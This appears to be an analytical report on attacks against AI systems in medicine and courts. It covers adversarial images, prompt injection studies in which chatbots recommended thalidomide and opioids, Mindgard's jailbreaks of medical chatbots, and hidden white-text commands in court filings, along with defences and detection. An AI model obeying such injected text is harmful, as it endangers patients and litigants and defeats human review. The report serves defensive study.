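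When the readers saw each fake they had missed beside a genuine X-ray of a diseased patient, they picked out the fake about 80% of the time. They knew that one of the two was fake, so they would have been right half the time by guessing.

The readers would also be of little use for detecting fakes in a clinic, because they wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays artificial. If one X-ray in 1,000 were a fake based on a real image, then at these rates the readers would wrongly flag more than 200 real X-rays for each fake they caught. Wang and colleagues caution that 80% of the images in their study were artificial, which may have changed how suspicious the readers were.

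### Who would gain

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*, point to American medical billing as a motive for such attacks. Many American doctors earn more by doing more procedures, and insurers use software to decide which claims to pay. Suppose an insurer requires a melanoma classifier to confirm the diagnosis before it pays for removing a mole. A dishonest dermatologist could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma. If the insurer began checking that each image showed the right patient, the dermatologist could instead add noise to a photograph of the patient's own harmless mole so that the classifier labels it melanoma. The dermatologist takes and submits the photograph, so the attack does not require breaking into a network.

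In other examples from the 2018 paper, an insurer could alter mildly abnormal retinal images to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company could alter the scans that measure whether tumours shrank in a trial. These are all hypothetical, but medical fraud is common. The paper mentions a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations.

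The doctor evidently didn't need adversarial noise. Finlayson and colleagues describe easier ways to influence a claim, such as billing for a more expensive service than the one provided, which they call rampant. Rotating an image can also change a classifier's answer, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle. Adversarial noise becomes worthwhile only when an insurer relies on an image classifier and has blocked the easier methods. A doctor would also need that classifier or a close enough substitute.

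Claimants who submit their own scans could alter them without access to a hospital or the insurer's model. Mirsky and colleagues imagine someone adding a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to their own scan to claim disability insurance, and Wang and colleagues warn that people could turn their own healthy X-ray into evidence of illness. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Tordjman on the same risk in insurance claims, lawsuits and Munchausen syndrome, in which people feign illness. However, the forgery deceives a person rather than an AI system if only a human assessor looks at the image.

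An outsider who wants to harm a particular patient has a much harder job, because they must get into the hospital's network, find the right scan and alter it before anyone reads it. Someone with that access could also delete scans or hold them to ransom, which is a more familiar way to make money. Mirsky and colleagues suggest a variant in which the criminal alters a few scans and demands payment for revealing which ones. Patients are probably at greater risk from the indirect effects of fraud, such as an unnecessary operation or an insurer's refusal to pay for a necessary one.

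### What a human reader would notice

Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may easily catch an attack that uses noise, because the AI's answer contradicts what the image plainly shows. For example, a radiologist who sees clear lungs has reason to question a report of disease. This check depends on an expert looking at the image, but in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of the first AI system that diagnoses from images without a clinician's input. That system reads retinal photographs, one of the image types in Finlayson's tests. Noise attacks are also harder to catch in borderline cases, where specialists disagree even about unaltered images, so an attacker would have reason to choose those cases.

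An added tumour doesn't produce this contradiction, since the radiologist sees it too. The patient's earlier scans and medical history may still raise doubts. The radiologists in Mirsky's study thought that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that the rest needed follow-up. A biopsy would find no cancer, but the patient would have gone through a frightening and risky procedure. An erased tumour is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to recheck a scan that looks clean.

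### Whether it has happened

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the most advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. That statement is now seven years old, and they do not describe searching adverse-event reports for medical devices, insurance-fraud prosecutions or hospitals' own disclosures, where a case would most likely surface. The 2026 reader studies report no real case either, but they tested how well people recognise fakes and did not look for crimes. It is therefore still uncertain whether anyone has altered a medical image to deceive a deployed AI system.

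A hospital might not recognise an attack of this kind, because a scan with added noise looks normal and the wrong answer looks like any other mistake by the model. Finlayson and colleagues propose that imaging devices store a hash, a short code calculated from the file, at the moment of capture. Investigators could recalculate the code later to check whether anyone had changed the file since. This would not expose a patch stuck to the lens, because the device would calculate the hash from an image that already included the patch's effect.

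## Steering medical chatbots and clinical decision support with inserted text

Many newer medical AI systems read ordinary language, so an attacker can change their answers by writing to them. Patients describe symptoms to chatbots, and doctors ask assistants to summarise records or suggest treatments. These systems rely on a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker inserts instructions into the text the model reads. Researchers have used this technique in laboratory studies to make models recommend dangerous drugs. Early in 2026, a security company also manipulated the public chatbot of a firm whose software renews prescriptions in Utah.

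### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

A language model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose a hospital's assistant receives the operator's standing instructions *s* (the system prompt), a doctor's question *q* and a patient's record *r*. The software joins all three into one sequence, and the model calculates

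*P(next token | s, q, r, answer so far)*

Any text in a language model's input can affect its answer, whoever wrote it, so a sentence in a medical record that reads like an instruction can change the answer just as a sentence from the operator can. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, attributes the problem to a fundamental flaw in language models, which have no built-in way to distinguish data from instructions.

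Developers try to separate the operator's instructions from other text by putting markers between the parts of the sequence and training the model to give the operator's part priority. This makes injection fail more often, but the priority is only a tendency learned from examples, so injected text worded differently from those examples may still work. A conventional database offers firmer protection because it can receive commands and data separately. If a patient's surname happened to be a database command, the software would store it as a name.

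Medical records make it especially hard to separate instructions from data. They are full of legitimate instructions that an assistant has to pass on, such as "stop the blood thinner five days before surgery", so a filter that removed every instruction would make the record useless. An attacker can also insert a false statement that a regulator has withdrawn a drug, which can change the model's advice as effectively as a command not to recommend it.

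### Routes into a clinical system

The simplest way to insert text is to type it into the chat as a patient. Anyone who can open the chatbot can do this, but the text normally affects only that person's conversation. The attacker in this case is also the patient, most likely trying to get a drug or a document that a doctor would refuse.

Attackers can also insert text through a compromised browser or app. Malicious code on the patient's device adds text to the message before it reaches the model, and the patient sees only what they typed. Malicious code in a plug-in, or in the software that connects the app to the model, can do the same.

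Inserted text can also reach the model through the patient's record, such as in a letter from another clinic or a document the patient has uploaded. In this kind of attack, called indirect injection, the doctor who asks for a summary does not know that the document contains instructions for the model. The method works in any document that a model reads, including a court filing, but in medicine it can harm a patient who had nothing to do with the attack.

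Finally, the text can sit inside an image. Multimodal models, also called vision-language models, read writing in a picture much as they read a typed message. Clusmann and colleagues (2025) studied this risk in cancer care in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They note that an attacker can hide instructions in invisible or encoded characters, blank space, file metadata and images. Unlike adversarial noise, hidden writing doesn't have to be calculated; the software only has to be able to read it. In July 2026, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, including Clusmann, published *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*.

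### Dangerous drugs in simulated consultations

The most detailed figures come from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team at Asan Medical Center in Seoul and other Korean institutions. The team wrote 12 clinical scenarios and had three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) respond to a simulated patient in each.

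Each dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, went through an assessment and asked for treatment. The model gave its main recommendation at turn four, answered a safety question at turn five and gave follow-up advice at turn six. In half the dialogues, software added hidden text to the patient's message at turn three. For milder cases, this text used the patient's details to make an unsuitable treatment seem reasonable. For the most dangerous drugs, it cited invented research or guidelines.

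The researchers ran every scenario three times on each model, with and without the inserted text. This gave 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls, 216 in total. The attack succeeded if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at turn four, which happened in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues, or 94.4%. The controls produced four unsafe recommendations, or 3.7%. (A breakdown by scenario in the same paper mentions only one, but the rate is low either way.)

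| Planted treatment | Recommended at turn four | Still recommended at turn six |
|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Oxycodone for a cough, headache or toothache | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Meperidine with an antidepressant that makes it dangerous | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The overall success rate combines very different kinds of harm. Red ginseng, a herbal remedy, accounts for 45 of the 108 attempts, and in some of these the main danger was a delay in proper treatment for diabetes or high blood pressure, whereas thalidomide can cause severe birth defects. But leaving ginseng out lowers the success rate only to 57 of 63, or about 90%, so the easier cases don't explain the high overall rate.

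GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended the planted treatment every time. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 dialogues and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. At turn six, Claude still gave the bad advice in 14 of 36 dialogues, compared with 30 for GPT-4o-mini and 31 for Gemini.

The turn-six figure for oxycodone is less alarming when compared with the controls. Without any attack, the models gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice at that turn in ten of 36 dialogues (28%), and the injection raised this to 50%.

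Lee and colleagues report a 91.7% success rate (33 of 36 dialogues) for extremely harmful advice, but that figure is probably mislabelled. Their list has five extremely harmful scenarios, which would make 45 dialogues. The paper seems to swap the two highest harm categories. If so, the correct figure is 42 of 45, or 93.3%, which does not change the conclusion.

### The test on larger models

In October 2025, the team tried a refined attack on three flagship models. This time, code in the browser added the hidden text to the patient's first message, and the conversation ran for four turns. The team tested only one scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five of five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. None recommended it in five control runs.

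With so few runs, even an attack that succeeded every time is statistically compatible with a true success rate of just under 50%. The older Claude 3 Haiku had refused to recommend thalidomide, but it faced a different attack, so the results don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weaker. Using a larger model was not enough to protect against the new attack. The makers of all three models have since released newer ones, and these results don't show how well those resist the same attack.

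Both experiments were laboratory studies in which researchers sent text to general-purpose models, without the record checks, prescribing software or staff that a clinic might use with them. If a chatbot recommended thalidomide, someone would still have to prescribe it and a pharmacist would have to fill the prescription before a patient took it. But people can buy ginseng without a prescription, and a supplement seller would have an obvious reason to plant advice recommending it.

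In the browser scenario, code that can rewrite a patient's question before it leaves the device can often also rewrite the answer on the screen, without involving the model. Malware that hijacks bank transfers uses the same kind of access. A model that better resists injection would give little protection against this, and the remedy would be to secure the app. Injection still has some advantages for the attacker, because the model tailors the false advice to the patient and generates further replies supporting it when the patient asks whether it is safe.

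Lee and colleagues argue that defenders should concentrate on stopping the injection, because planted advice often looks like normal advice and attackers can change their wording to avoid a keyword filter. This is convincing for a chatbot that only produces text. When a system issues prescriptions, defenders can also use ordinary software to check the final order against a list, regardless of the conversation that led to it, because the order has to name a real drug and dose.

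### False recommendations in discharge notes

Text inserted into a medical record can be a false claim rather than an instruction. In a *Lancet Digital Health* study, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models with 3.4 million prompts. Their material included hospital discharge notes containing false recommendations, health myths from social media and 300 clinician-approved scenarios. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, an article discussing the study, reports that existing safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language.

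A false recommendation in a discharge note differs from prompt injection in the strict sense because it contains no hidden command. A model that repeats it is doing its assigned task with false information, so even a model that ignored every hidden command could fail. A family doctor might believe the same note, much as the radiologists in Mirsky's study believed the added tumours were real. The better remedy is to establish who wrote the note and check its advice against the rest of the record. The damage is limited to patients whose records contain the false text, whereas false training material can affect everyone who uses the model.

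AI medical scribes, which turn consultations into written notes, add to the text that models produce and later read. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* describes bypassing the safeguards of one such product, Heidi, so that it produced something like clinical decisions. Emergency departments across New Zealand use Heidi, and more than 1,250 clinicians there have access. Its Australian maker said it had patched the specific flaw before Mindgard published. The person operating the tool carried out the attack, so the test doesn't show that a patient could change a doctor's notes by saying particular words during a consultation.

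### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Manipulating a chatbot is more dangerous when its output can lead directly to a prescription. On 6 January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a New York company that runs an online clinic and builds medical AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI take part legally in prescription renewal decisions. The agreement was possible because a 2024 law allows Utah to waive certain rules for AI companies during a trial. The contract, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), runs for 12 months from signing.

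The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how the programme handles a renewal. The patient visits the programme's website and confirms their identity. The chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history, and the software looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

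The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances, the legal category that includes opioids. It can renew about 190 drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

Human review is meant to shrink in three phases. Doctors first approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then review each one soon after the system issues it, and finally check only a random sample. The company describes a looser second phase, in which it would sample only 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

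### What Mindgard did to the public chatbot

Mindgard tested Doctronic's chatbot in January, soon after its pilot began, and Axios reported the findings in March in *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. The testers gave the chatbot fake official announcements, which it treated as true. It then spread false claims about vaccines, tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment.

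Mindgard said it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message on 25 January saying the issue was resolved. On 27 January, Mindgard told Doctronic that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. The support system closed the ticket again on 29 January. Mindgard sells tools for testing AI, so it benefits from a striking result, but Doctronic did not deny that the chatbot had produced the text.

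The Axios headline overstates what the test showed. Mindgard attacked the live chatbot that Doctronic offers to the general public, not the version that handles renewals in Utah. The attack did not produce a prescription or change the answers that other users received. The press accounts do not give the number of attempts, so it is unclear how often such an attack would work.

Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News that the Utah system was "structurally different from what was tested". It takes medicines from the patient's records, can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. If it detects unusual behaviour, it sends the case to a doctor. Pavelle argued that even if a chatbot said it would triple a dose, it could not change the code that issues prescriptions. All of the company's programmes exclude controlled substances,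 and outside Utah a licensed doctor reviews every prescription.

If this description is accurate, it is a good answer to the OxyContin finding, because the rest of the software cannot carry out the request even if the model fails to detect a lie. But outsiders must largely take the description on trust. Garraghan replied that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed.

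The safeguards also leave room for smaller errors. Axios notes that a malicious user could influence a renewal recommendation or a medical summary within a session. A patient might stay on an ordinary drug that no longer suits them because the system overlooked a side effect, a new illness or a pregnancy. Patients gain little from injecting text themselves, since they can deny having side effects to a chatbot or a human doctor. Someone else's code on the patient's device would be a more serious threat because it could cause the error even when the patient answered honestly.

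A doctor's review helps only if the doctor sees reliable information. If the same model interviews the patient and writes the summary, a successful injection could distort the doctor's evidence as well as the recommendation. Reading the full conversation would let the doctor notice that something odd had happened, but it would take longer. Doctronic also uses a second AI layer to monitor conversations for danger. If that layer runs a similar model on the same text, the same manipulation may work on both.

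### The licensing board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately (the Associated Press dates the letter to March). The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The letter does not mention Mindgard, and the board's objection would apply even if nobody attacked the system.

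The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, some of which the state adopted. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but the board's role is advisory. In a footnote, officials reminded the members that the board may make such recommendations only through public meetings.

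That argument supports the first phase but has little bearing on the later ones, in which a prescription can reach a pharmacy before any doctor has seen it. The officials said the system would have to demonstrate consistent safety before each step.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status note, addressed the red-team findings about three months into operation. It said that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users" and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The claim about harm covers only typical users, who are not trying to deceive the system. The absence of reported incidents is also limited evidence, particularly about rare attacks, because the company had made only two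 monthly submissions.

### Agreement with doctors is not resistance to attack

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctors who did not agree wanted more information, and a second doctor then reviewed the file. Counting approval from either doctor raised the figure to 97%. The 91% is the fairer measure of how often one doctor would have approved the renewal, because a second review held only after an objection can only raise the agreement rate.

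The system declined to recommend renewal in the remaining 28% of cases. Reviewers agreed with 69% of these decisions and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save honest patients trouble, but it could also make the system more likely to approve a renewal based on a misleading answer.

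The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. More importantly for security, the figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed, because they describe how the system handled real patients, most of whom presumably wanted a routine renewal and answered truthfully. To measure that, a red team would need permission to test the Utah version and record whether a manipulated conversation changes an order, a summary or only the chatbot's words.

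Utah has since tightened some of the arrangements. State slides list outside validation of the company's data, stricter requirements for continuity of care and the removal of one drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says two drugs were removed. Officials have also set up a working group with the licensing board.

In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, but in October Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every recommendation. HealthDay confirmed on 4 November that the state had kept the programme. The 12-month agreement is due to end in January 2027 unless the parties extend it.

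Utah has meanwhile approved similar pilots. One lets August AI renew medicines for long-term conditions. Another lets Nolla Health's app choose among eight acne creams and gels from a face scan and the patient's medical history, without a doctor writing the prescription. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will help oversee the wider effort. August AI needs written approval before it reduces human review. At Nolla, a doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and reviews those for the next 400 afterwards, on a weekly basis. After that, a doctor must check at least 10% each month.

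Sampling of this kind is better at finding common faults than rare attacks. If doctors reviewed a random 10% of prescriptions, someone who obtained five by deception would have about a 59% chance that none were reviewed. Doctors would also review a prescription only after the patient had received the medicine.

### Safety reminders

Operators can also try to make the model itself more careful by adding a safety reminder to the prompt, which is a short instruction to put the patient's safety first. This costs almost nothing and requires no retraining.

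The reminder is part of the same input sequence as the patient's message and any text an attacker has inserted. It makes a safe answer more likely but cannot forbid an unsafe one, which is what Utah's block on controlled substances is designed to do. If, hypothetically, a reminder cut unsafe choices from 10% to 5% of decisions, the model would still choose unsafely about 50 times in 1,000.

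## Hidden instructions in court filings and documents sent to public bodies

Some courts now put filings through a language model before a judge reads them, so a party who wants a particular decision can hide instructions to the model in text that a human reader won't see. In 2026, labour courts in the Brazilian states of Pará and Bahia fined lawyers for trying this. A court in Connecticut also penalised a litigant for it, although that court wasn't using AI.

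### From the file to the judge

A lawyer uploads a petition to the court's case system, usually as a PDF. A document tool then handles it in three steps.

1. Software extracts the text from the file.
2. A language model receives that text with an instruction from the court's staff, such as to summarise the petition or draft a ruling.
3. A judge or an assistant reads the result, compares it with the file and decides what to keep.

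A hidden command changes a decision only if it reaches the model, the model follows it and the reader doesn't notice.

Hidden text in a PDF easily reaches the model. The file stores characters along with their font, size, colour and other display details. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the Mato Grosso bar association, explains that most AI systems extract the characters and treat their appearance as secondary. They therefore extract a white sentence on a white page like any other. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads an image of the page instead, so it misses text that leaves no visible mark, but Sagin notes that modern systems rarely rely on OCR when a file already contains text. The model then receives the hidden sentence in the same sequence as the court's own instruction, as happens with text inserted into a medical record.

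Brazil's courts are an obvious place to try hidden instructions because they use AI on a large scale. By 2023, a national repository held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text for AI systems to use. According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, the tool in both labour court cases was Galileu, which a regional labour court in southern Brazil developed and the Superior Council of Labour Justice extended to other courts. Galileu helps judges and their staff draft rulings. A national resolution forbids automated judgments and requires a person to review what such tools produce.

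### Three rulings

The table sets out the three cases. The Bahia details come from the ruling of the regional labour court, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região. The Pará details come mainly from Sagin, who quotes the ruling. The Connecticut details come from the law firm Alston & Bird and from 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

| | Pará | Bahia | Connecticut |
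|---|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 12 May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Who filed the text | two lawyers for a worker | a lawyer for a worker | a plaintiff without a lawyer |
| What it asked for | a superficial reply that left the documents unchallenged | approval of every request | agreement with the motion |
| Court's AI tool | Galileu | Galileu | none |
| Penalty | 10% of the claim, about R$84,250 | 10% of the claim plus R$30,000 | loss of electronic filing |

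Whether anyone appealed against these penalties is not established.

### Pará: who found the text, and who was meant to read it

The hidden sentence in the Pará petition was an instruction for any AI to contest the petition superficially. Contesting a petition is the job of the defendant, in this case the employer, so the wording suits a tool used by the employer's lawyer better than one used by a judge. The court thought the lawyers could have been targeting either. It is not established whom the lawyers said they were targeting.

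Accounts also differ on how the sentence was found. Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, writes that Galileu identified it during the judge's review, and cites a report from the news outlet G1 that the tool issued an alert and automatically blocked the suspicious content. TecnoAndroid's *Prompt injection in tribunale* reports that the judge noticed an anomaly while Galileu processed the file. Sagin writes that the court exposed the words by changing the font colour, and doubts that Brazilian courts' systems generally filter such text automatically.

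Galileu most likely flagged something odd and the judge then uncovered the words, since the Bahia ruling describes a similar sequence. That would make these accounts compatible. The claim of an automatic block has weaker support, because Zeller is the general counsel of a security company and is repeating a news report.

The judge relied on the duty of good faith and on article 77 of Brazil's Civil Procedure Code, which allows a fine of up to 20% of the claim for an act against the dignity of justice. The article normally exempts lawyers and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge held that this exemption protects lawyers defending a client, not those who sabotage the court's systems. He also ruled that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not it deceived anyone.

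The hidden command probably deceived nobody. The employer never answered the claim, so the command had no defence to weaken, and the court found no concrete harm. The worker won part of the claim. The Pará bar suspended the two lawyers for 30 days, according to Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026).

### Bahia: an alert, then a check by staff

The Bahia case is the best documented because the ruling describes the detection step by step. Galileu flagged "anomalous imperative behaviour" in a motorcycle courier's appeal against his former employer, but highlighted only the last two words of the hidden sentence. The judge's staff copied the document into a word processor and found the rest below the lawyer's signature. The court's technology department and the team at the court that had developed Galileu both confirmed the finding.

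The appeal is dated 6 May, six days before the Pará ruling, so the lawyer could not have copied the idea from that case or taken it as a warning. The judges found both bad-faith litigation and an act against the dignity of justice, and imposed a separate fine for each. Judge Léa Nunes wanted to fine the courier too, but her two colleagues outvoted her because he had played no part in writing the appeal. The court also referred the lawyer to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors.

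The courier then won his appeal. The judges granted him overtime, compensation for shortened breaks, extra pay for stockroom work and a penalty for severance pay that the employer had split into instalments. The award was close to what the hidden sentence had asked for, but the court wrote that it had ignored the command completely, and its reasons support that. For example, the judges disregarded the employer's witness because he had denied bonus payments that the employer's own representative admitted. The lawyer could evidently have won the appeal without the hidden sentence, which put his licence at risk.

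The ruling supports the conclusion that the command did not change the judgment. But because it doesn't describe any draft that Galileu generated before or after the alert, it can't show how the model would have responded if nobody had noticed the command.

### Connecticut: a command with no reader

Matthew Elliott was suing a medical company, the New York Bariatric Group, over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. A court clerk had refused his request for a default judgment. According to Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing*, he filed a document with hidden text on 26 July. The text, in tiny white type, contained instructions for any AI model to agree with him and treat the clerk's refusal as a mistake to correct.

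A person at the court found the hidden text after noticing that two of Elliott's filings had more white space than his others. Judge Walter Spader Jr. warned Elliott to stop, but he hid more text in later filings, this time jokes and a link to a cartoon clip.

Spader compared the command to a private message to the judge, which the other side can't see or answer. He cited a similar Brazilian case but found no earlier American one, according to JetStream Security. He also wrote that the attempt's failure did not excuse it. Because Elliott had no lawyer, the judge chose a mild penalty. The lawsuit continues, but Elliott must file on paper. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* quotes the judge as saying he welcomes litigants' use of AI to prepare filings.

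Elliott called his text an "audit". He argued that nobody would discover the instruction if the court used no AI, and that it would reveal the court's use of AI if there was any. But someone discovered it without using AI. Elliott also didn't need to ask for a favourable answer to conduct an audit, because asking for a harmless, recognisable word would have revealed an AI reader just as well.

He made a better point about the penalty when he told 404 Media that paper filing would not stop faint grey text, which a scanner could still pick up. But white text disappears in print, and a careful reader can see grey text.

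404 Media asked ChatGPT to rule on the motion, and ChatGPT rejected it. When the reporters asked about a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. The test was informal and didn't include a copy of the motion without the text, so it can't rule out that the text influenced the ruling. ChatGPT also appears to have mentioned the text only when asked, so a clerk who didn't ask might have received no warning.

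### More cases in Brazil

In May, São Paulo's state court reported hidden text in standardised petitions that one lawyer had filed in Campinas and the state capital. Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026) reports that the lawyer used the text to request free legal aid, urgent relief and a summons to the defendant. These requests were shrewder than asking to win outright, because a busy judge may give routine decisions at the start of a case less thought than a final judgment. Judges found the text while using AI tools under supervision. One of them rejected the requests and fined the lawyer ten minimum wages.

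In June, a judge in Paraíba fined another lawyer a total of R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). Estado de Minas describes two cases at the Superior Court of Justice in September. In one, the court fined a municipality 10% of the value of the case because its attorney's appeal contained a hidden command, whereas the client in the Bahia case paid nothing.

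The Supreme Federal Court had its first case in the same month. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reports that the lawyer admitted the strategy and said "anguish" had driven him to it. Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes, so the command, like Elliott's, may have had no AI system to act on.

*Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reports that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a second lawyer R$5,000 by 1 October. The security module of the court's AI platform had detected a line in the filing's header instructing the AI to refuse all GPT commands. It is not clear how that would have helped the lawyer's client. According to Notícias Manhã's *Moraes multa advogado em R$ 5 mil por tentar burlar STF*, the lawyer said he had filed a text written by a colleague and knew nothing about the line. Moraes did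 not accept this as an excuse, though a template or borrowed draft can carry hidden text into a filing without the signer's knowledge.

### Screening for hidden text

The simplest screening method is to copy the text into another program and read it there, as the staff in Bahia did. This works for a suspicious file but takes too long to do for every petition. Software can do the same job by comparing the extracted text with what OCR reads from the page. Anything that appears only in the extracted text is worth checking, although poor scans will produce many harmless differences.

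A court can also give the model only the OCR text. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* claims that the company's legal assistant works this way and so never receives white text or extremely small type. The claim is plausible for invisible text, but it comes from the vendor. OCR would still pass along a command in ordinary black type on page 180 of an appendix, where a person could see it but probably won't look.

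Hidden instructions are as difficult to filter by wording here as in medical records, because legitimate text contains orders such as "summon the defendant". A petition may also quote a hidden command in order to complain about it.

CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note from a research centre of the Minas Gerais courts, recommends filtering out hidden text and using a second model to check the first one's work. It also offers judges a defensive prompt that tells the model to ignore commands from the parties and report any it finds. The prompt has the same limits as the safety reminders for medical chatbots.

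The last part of the prompt is a mistake. It tells the model to draft a passage condemning the party and setting the fine at the maximum. The same note says that staff should never let AI decide the merits of a case, and that a judge must warn the party before imposing this kind of fine. The draft would also punish the client, whom the courts in Pará and Bahia both spared. A false alarm could therefore give a busy judge a ready-made draft penalizing an innocent person.

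Other Brazilian courts have begun to coordinate their response. In June, the National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2026) sent courts a technical note proposing measures to prevent, detect and audit hidden commands. In July, the state court of Acre adopted the Minas Gerais note and a federal court's security protocol (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026).

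### Only detected attempts become cases

None of these cases shows that a hidden command changed a judgment. This is only weak evidence that such commands fail, because courts disregard the ones they find, and a ruling changed by an undetected command would look like any other, so nobody would open a case about it.

Suppose that people make *N* attempts and courts detect a share *d* of them. Let *f* be the share of undetected commands that change the tool's draft, and *m* the share of those drafts that a judge accepts. Then

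*recorded cases = N · d*

*changed decisions = N · (1 − d) · f · m*

Take 40 recorded cases, and assume that *f* is 20% and *m* is 50%. If courts detect 80% of attempts, there were 50 attempts and about one changed decision. If they detect only 20%, there were 200 attempts and about 16 changed decisions. The public record would look the same in both situations. (All these figures are invented.)

Hidden instructions that are detected may also be more likely to fail, because a model that recognises a sentence as a command is more likely to report it and less likely to obey it. Courts with weak tools would then record the fewest cases even though hidden instructions had altered the most drafts there.

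Reports that the problem is growing need the same caution. The Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros (2026), a lawyers' institute, wrote in May of a growing number of hidden commands and pointed to recent press coverage. More people may be hiding commands, but judges also began looking for and finding them that spring. The Superior Court of Justice now requires staff to certify attempts in the case file, which will improve the count of detected attempts. To estimate how many go undetected, a court could search a random sample of old filings for hidden text and compare any drafts an AI tool wrote from them with new drafts made from copies without the hidden text.

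Incident databases can make failed attempts look successful. The OECD's entry *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* includes the machine-generated claim that the court's AI "was intentionally misled", but the ruling found only an attempt. The OECD classes the Connecticut case more carefully, as a hazard rather than an incident, because the court uses no AI.

### Tenders, claims, applications and public chatbots

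A tool that reads tenders, benefit claims, or visa and grant applications may extract text in the same way, so a hidden sentence could reach its model too. The court rulings don't establish whether anyone has manipulated such a tool or a government chatbot. They are also a poor guide to how often it might happen, because court filings get unusual scrutiny. The opposing side has a reason to look for tricks in them, and a judge has to give written reasons. The funder may be the only one who sees a grant application, so a rejected rival can't inspect it.

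The benefit to an attacker also depends on the decision. In a tender, a slightly better summary could move a bid from second place to first. It is harder to get a false benefit claim approved with text alone if the agency checks income and identity against its own records. Manipulating a public chatbot matters most if the chatbot can change records or also reads pages that outsiders can edit.

Public bodies may be most exposed in recruitment. Alston & Bird write that job applicants routinely hide commands in their CVs to get past AI screening, though the firm gives no figures and does not refer specifically to public employers.

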